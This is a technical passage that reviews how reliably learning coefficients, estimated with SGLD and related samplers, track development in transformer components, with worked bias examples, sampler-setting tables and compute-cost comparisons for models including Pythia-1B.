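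| Weights | s | Ablation effect | Exact coefficient | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.0007 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.07 |

The second and fourth components are equally important to the model, but the data determine one quantity in the second and a hundred in the fourth. Similarly, a head that applies one very useful rule and a head that stores many rarely useful phrases could have the same ablation effect but very different coefficients. This is the strongest theoretical reason to measure the coefficient as well as the ablation effect. It fits Wang and colleagues' finding that heads with more memorised phrases had higher coefficients.

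The estimates for these two components are almost the same because, in such shallow directions, the estimate nearly follows the total curvature, which both components share. A real head also has steep directions, which the estimate counts more accurately, so the estimate may still partly distinguish between real heads.

*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* describes a known case in GPT-2, an older public language model, where some heads suppress tokens that earlier heads have copied. There is evidence that these heads contribute to self-repair, in which the rest of a network compensates for an ablation. Suppose that a suppressing head always cancels a third of what a copying head adds. When a researcher ablates the copying head, the suppression also disappears, so the output changes by only two-thirds of what the copying head had added.

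This is equivalent to reducing s by a third, which cuts the ablation effect by more than half. Partial compensation doesn't change the exact coefficient, which stays at ½ because the loss still rises quadratically when the copying head's weight changes. If the compensation is complete, however, the coefficient and the ablation effect are both zero, as with two fully redundant components.

### A sorting model with readable circuits

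*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* compares the coefficient with loss in a network small enough that we can see directly what each head does. The network has one layer with two attention heads and sorts lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. Multiplying a head's weight matrices by the network's input and output matrices gives a table of how strongly attending to each number promotes each possible answer. For example, if a head copies the numbers from 10 to 20, its table has large values along that part of the diagonal. The researchers plotted these tables throughout training and found three stages.

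| Stage | What the heads do | Loss | Coefficient | Circuit rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial learning | Start copying numbers | Falls steeply | Rises quickly | Constant |
| Overlap | Copy overlapping ranges | Roughly flat | Roughly flat | Constant |
| Vocabulary splitting | Divide the numbers between them | Falls | Falls | Falls |

Circuit rank is the sum of the ranks of the heads' tables, including those that determine where each head attends. Its drop at the start of the last stage is not evidence that it can date that stage, because the researchers defined the stage as beginning when the rank started to drop.

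Loss on ordinary lists also fell when the heads divided the numbers between them, so the coefficient wasn't needed to detect the change. But the coefficient showed that the new solution was simpler, which the loss alone could not. A targeted loss showed that the improvement on lists like those in training did not extend to lists whose numbers were closer together, with an average gap of 2.2 instead of 4.7. Similarly, in the regression model's third stage, the coefficient fell while the model became worse at handling unusually large inputs.

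Earlier runs on the same task show how each signal can fail. In a version with one head, accuracy reached 100% at around step 100, so it could not reflect a simplification that lowered the coefficient around step 1,000. When the researchers trained two heads without weight decay, the circuit rank stayed constant, but the coefficient fell as the heads began to specialise. When they added noise to the training lists, one head took on a role roughly opposite to the other's, and the circuit rank dropped after about 2,400 steps, but the coefficient did not fall.

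These coefficients describe the whole network, so even when they fell at the right time, the researchers needed the tables to see which head handled which numbers. Such tables are much harder to interpret in a network with many layers, where a head's input isn't a simple list of tokens. A component coefficient would be more useful there but also harder to check.

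## Reliability and cost of the estimates

Even if the exact component coefficient contains information that simpler signals lack, researchers only have an estimate of it. Some errors in that estimate change during training, so they can look like development.

### What the theory guarantees

Watanabe proved that the estimate approaches the exact coefficient as the number of samples n grows, as long as β shrinks like 1/log n. The proof also requires that the checkpoint be a local minimum, that no equally good setting nearby have a lower coefficient, and that the draws stay in a bounded region. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) acknowledge in *From Global to Local* that the usual Gaussian penalty violates the last condition, because it makes distant draws unlikely but still possible.

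The finite temperature probably matters more. The penalty makes the estimate depend on curvature, and the estimate can also approach its limit very slowly as nβ grows. For example, the loss u²v² has an exact coefficient of ½ and a multiplicity m of 2. According to an expansion from Ji and colleagues, an ideal estimate falls short of the exact value by about (m − 1)/log(nβ), which is 0.14 when nβ is 1,000 and still 0.07 when it is a million. Even a perfect sampler would therefore underestimate this coefficient at any temperature researchers are likely to use.

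### Checkpoints that are still learning

A checkpoint that is not a minimum causes a larger error, and Ji and colleagues derive the size of that error for one weight. Suppose the loss is ½(u − b)² with b = 0.2, the inverse temperature nβ is 100, and γ is 1. The checkpoint is at u = 0, so the weight is still 0.2 from the minimum.

1. The draws centre on 100 × 0.2/101, or 0.198, which is almost exactly the minimum. Their variance is 1/101.
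2. The average loss over the draws is about 0.005.
3. The loss at the checkpoint is ½ × 0.2², or 0.02.
4. The estimate is 100 × (0.005 − 0.02), or about −1.5.

A true coefficient can't be negative, since a region of low-loss settings can't grow as the tolerance tightens. The estimate is negative because the draws found a better setting than the checkpoint. With a for nβ, the general formula is

λ̂ = a/(2(a + γ)) − a²b²(a + 2γ)/(2(a + γ)²).

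The first term, 0.495 here, is what the sampler would return at the minimum. The second term is the bias, which makes the estimate negative once the checkpoint is more than about 0.1 from the minimum.

An estimate that is too low but still positive is harder to recognize as wrong than a negative one. In this example, as training moves u from 0 to 0.2, the estimate rises from −1.5 to 0.5, even though the curvature and the exact coefficient at the minimum (½) stay the same. A researcher could easily mistake the rise for the weight becoming more constrained.

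The same calculation shows what happens in a component with many weights. In directions where the penalty is much stronger than the curvature, the bias adds up to

−(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ,

where g is the gradient over those directions. With Wang and colleagues' settings (nβ = 30 and γ = 200), this is −4.5 times the squared gradient norm. The estimate therefore partly contains one of the simpler signals, with its sign reversed, and a head that is learning quickly gets a lower value than it should. For a gradient norm of 0.1 the effect is negligible, and for a norm of 2 it is −18, which would matter for heads whose coefficients run up to about 80. Computing the gradient norms at the same checkpoints would show how large the bias is.

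Ji and colleagues remove this bias by using the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions as the loss, because every checkpoint is then a minimum. The two-layer transformer's curves are worth recomputing with that loss to see which of their turning points remain.

### Changing the sampler's settings

A modest change in settings may affect when the estimated coefficient falls, as in the third stage of the two-layer transformer. In the original study, the whole-network coefficient fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500. When Wang and colleagues used other datasets and raised nβ from 23 to 30, it fell between about steps 5,500 and 8,000 on several of those datasets. They attribute the difference mostly to the new nβ.

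This is plausible, because a higher nβ gives shallow directions more weight. With γ at 200, the increase raises the contribution of a direction with curvature 1 by 26% and that of a direction with curvature 100 by 2%. If shallow and steep directions develop at different times, the increase shifts the turning point of their sum. Rerunning one dataset at both values of nβ would show whether this is right.

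If these figures are right, a 30% change in one setting moved the start of a 2,000-step stage by 1,000 steps. That shift is too small to undermine the finding that the two induction heads form several thousand steps apart, but claims to date a change to within a few hundred steps are hard to believe without a check at other settings.

The step size η can matter even more. SGLD moves in finite jumps, and in a steep direction it may overshoot the minimum. For a quadratic loss with curvature h, Ji and colleagues derive a formula whose long-run value is the ideal estimate divided by

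1 − η(nβh + γ)/4.

The table applies it to Wang and colleagues' settings, including their step size of 0.001, and to a step ten times smaller.

| Curvature | Ideal sampler | Step size 0.001 | Step size 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 2.34 | 0.51 |
| 200 | 0.48 | Diverges | 0.57 |

No quadratic direction should contribute more than ½ to the estimate, but with the larger step a direction of curvature 100 contributes more than 2. Above a curvature of about 127, each step lands farther from the minimum than the one before. The largest curvature Wang and colleagues found in the whole network was about 5,000, so some directions were probably far above this limit.

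The published curves are nevertheless smooth and finite. This may be because the steepest directions involve weights outside the heads, or because the loss levels off before the draws get far. The formula also leaves out noise from small batches. Still, anyone reusing these settings should halve the step size and check that the estimates stay the same.

### How far the draws move in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues measured how far SGLD moves the weights in a much larger model. They ran two chains in each of 24 cases, covering five components and the full model at four checkpoints. They used the optimiser from DevInterp 2.0, a software library for estimating learning coefficients that Snell, Wind and colleagues released in 2026. The library is the method's reference implementation, so the results apply to the tool that many researchers would use.

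Under its standard localisation, with γ at 100 and nβ at n/log n, or 636, the result depended on the step size:

| Setting | Median movement, in typical weight sizes | Chains that preserved predictions |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 100, step size 0.00001 | 2.96 | 0 of 48 |
| γ = 100, step size 0.0001 | 6.88 | 0 of 48 |
| Sweep of all components, γ from 0.012 to 0.1 | 4.76 | 0 of 48 |
| γ = 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 48 of 48 |

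Moving every weight by three times its typical size leaves little of the original component. Running the first setting for longer would move the weights even further, because the penalty had barely begun to act after 160 updates. Based on the formula for the penalty's effect, the movement would eventually reach about eight times the typical weight size.

Most of the estimates were meaningless as coefficients because they were negative. Under the standard settings, 21 to 24 of the 24 cases were negative, depending on the step size and nβ, and the median with the smaller step was −172. Pythia-1B learned from general text, so it was not at a minimum of the loss on bracket strings, and the chains fine-tuned it on those strings. At the final checkpoint, they lowered the full model's loss on closing brackets from 1.38 to 0.81. The one-weight example shows the same error on a much smaller scale.

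Tightening the penalty doesn't solve the problem. Limiting the movement to 0.05 times the typical weight size requires a γ of about 700,000. The loss gradient then has almost no influence on the draws, which are nearly the same as random Gaussian displacements. Averaging the loss over such displacements measures the Fisher trace, which a researcher can estimate without running a chain.

In principle, raising nβ along with γ would restore the influence of the loss. Ji and colleagues tried this with a Metropolis-adjusted sampler, which rejects some proposed moves to correct for the finite step size. In each of 630 settings, they compared a run on the real loss with a run on its quadratic approximation. Both runs passed the convergence check in 405 settings. Most failures came at an nβ of 100,000 or more, where steep directions require such small steps that the sampler takes too long to explore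 the shallow ones. The estimate also begins to differ from a trace in an interesting way at these temperatures.

These results don't carry over directly to the two-layer transformer. Its heads have about 33,000 weights each, compared with 2.1 million in Pythia-1B, so the same noise per weight does less total damage. Wang and colleagues also used text like the training data for most estimates, which should reduce the fine-tuning. But at a γ of 200, an unconstrained weight can still move by about 0.07, and whether that is small depends on the size of the weights. Reporting how far the weights moved and how much the predictions changed alongside each coefficient would take almost no extra work.

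### Whether the ranking is safer than the values

Wang and colleagues believe the estimates rank the heads correctly. If so, the estimates can be used to compare heads at a single checkpoint, even if their absolute values are wrong.

Pythia-1B provides some evidence that the ranking of components can be stable even when the estimates are far from converged. In their sweep of all components, Ji and colleagues averaged the loss over every update. When they used only the last 60 draws instead, the estimates were typically 1.9 times as large, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.994. The chains had clearly not converged, since the loss was still rising during those 60 draws in about 90% of cases.

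A stable ranking may still be wrong. Both averages came from the same chains, which moved the weights much too far. Ji and colleagues also halved and doubled the radius and inverse temperature of their Metropolis sampler for 18 components, and the rankings again hardly changed. But all those settings were in the range where the estimate is proportional to the trace, so the rankings were unlikely to change much.

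Over a wider range, even a perfect sampler can reverse the order. Suppose component A has one direction with curvature 1,000 and component B has 100 directions with curvature 1.

| nβ/γ | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.15 | 0.50 | 6.5 |
| Exact coefficient | 0.5 | 50 |

At the lower setting, A ranks above B, the reverse of the true order. Wang and colleagues' ratio of 0.15 gives the right order here, but it could still give the wrong order for other mixtures of steep and shallow directions.

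Working out when a component changed also requires comparing it with itself at different times, and the defence is weaker for that comparison. The bias from being away from a minimum is usually larger early in training than late, so it doesn't cancel between checkpoints. Turning points that appear under every one of several settings would be better evidence than the ranking at any one checkpoint.

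### Tests against known coefficients

Researchers can check a sampler properly when they know the correct value, but an early check compared two samplers instead. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) acknowledges that using stochastic gradients loses the theoretical guarantee of an unbiased estimate, so it compares SGLD with a Metropolis-adjusted sampler on a network with two hidden layers of twenty neurons. The two agreed for datasets of 100 to 100,000 samples. This suggests that SGLD's approximations caused little error there, but the step size was 0.00001, a hundredth of the one in the two-layer transformer study.

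Hitchcock and Hoogland built a stronger test from deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in turn. These networks can represent only linear functions, but many combinations of matrices give the same function, and mathematicians have worked out the exact learning coefficients. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers on networks with up to about 100 million parameters. SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning was the most accurate. It takes smaller steps for weights whose recent gradients have been large, which should help with the overshooting described above.

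Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge that no theory explains why these samplers succeed. Most existing convergence proofs require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so any such network with two or more layers breaks this condition. Other results show that simple Langevin samplers can diverge when it is broken. Hitchcock and Hoogland argue that a sampler can still measure the neighbourhood of one minimum well without exploring the whole landscape, and their benchmark supports this.

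The benchmark doesn't transfer easily to components. If we freeze every layer but one at an exact solution, the output is linear in the remaining weights and the loss is exactly quadratic. The layer's coefficient is then half the rank of the combined matrix before it, multiplied by the rank of the combined matrix after it. A sampler could pass this test without showing that it can detect anything beyond curvature.

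Networks with nonlinear hidden units are a harder test. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives an upper bound on the coefficient λ at certain singular points, and notes that known values are useful for validating estimates. The rule for 2λ selects terms from the expansion of the network's output. Each term counts as the power of the input weights at which it first appears, and the selected terms can add up to at most the number of those weights.

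One example is a network with one input, one output and three hidden units that use the swish activation function, where the correct output is always zero. With all six weights at zero, the bound on 2λ is found by counting how many of the numbers 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on can be added in order without the total exceeding 3. The first two add up to 3, so 2λ is at most 2 and the learning coefficient λ is at most 1. Kurumadani reports that the bound matches the known coefficient for networks with one input. It can be too high for networks with more inputs.

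In this example, half the number of weights is 3, and half the rank of the Hessian is 0 because the Hessian is all zeros. If only one hidden unit's two weights, u and v, may vary, the loss is roughly proportional to u²v² and the component coefficient is ½, even though the Hessian is still zero. A sampler that returned the right values here would pass a real test of what proponents claim, but the slow convergence for u²v² shows why this would be difficult.

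### What each signal costs

The compute needed per component is easiest to compare in forward passes of a single text through the network. In the table, a gradient counts as three forward passes and a Hessian-vector product as six, both common approximations. The figures assume Ji and colleagues' bracket strings and settings, with 128 strings for the gradient norm as well. The last column gives the estimated compute for measuring all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints, as a share of the compute used to train Pythia-1B on about 300 billion tokens.

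| Signal | Work for one component at one checkpoint | Forward passes | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-change norm | Subtract two sets of weights | 0 | Almost none |
| Gradient norm | One gradient, shared by all components | 3 | 0.001% |
| Ablation effect | One forward pass on 128 strings | 128 | 0.04% |
| Gain Fisher | Four forward passes on 128 strings | 512 | 0.2% |
| SGLD estimate | 2 chains of 160 updates on 8 strings | 7,680 | 2% |
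| Fisher trace | 64 Hessian-vector products on 128 strings | 49,000 | 16% |
| Metropolis estimate | 4 chains of 768 moves on 128 strings | 393,000 | 120% |

These figures don't include the compute saved by storing the results of layers below the component, which could roughly halve several of them. They also don't account for differences in the quality of the estimates. SGLD appears to need less compute than the Fisher trace because it used short chains and small batches, and its chains had not converged. Using Wang and colleagues' four chains of 200 draws would increase its compute to about 19,000 forward passes at the same batch size. The Metropolis sampler did converge at the final checkpoint, but running it throughout training would take about as much compute as training the model.

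A curvature trace does not clearly take less compute than a learning coefficient. In the two-layer transformer, Wang and colleagues found that the two took similar amounts of compute, but that the trace was easier to tune. Using fewer random vectors makes the trace noisier without changing what it measures. The temperature, penalty and step size of the sampler used to estimate the coefficient can all change the result, and testing every combination of five values for each takes 125 runs before the final measurement.

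Estimating the traces of all components together takes much less compute than estimating each one separately. If the random vector covers all the network's weights, each Hessian-vector product contributes to every component's trace, because the terms that link different components average out to zero. The estimates are noisier, but 64 products take about 340 forward passes per component instead of 49,000. The same draws can't be reused across coefficients, because estimating each coefficient requires the rest of the network to stay frozen.

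A researcher could do less sampling by estimating coefficients only for a few components near a suspected change, but would then need another signal to decide where to look.
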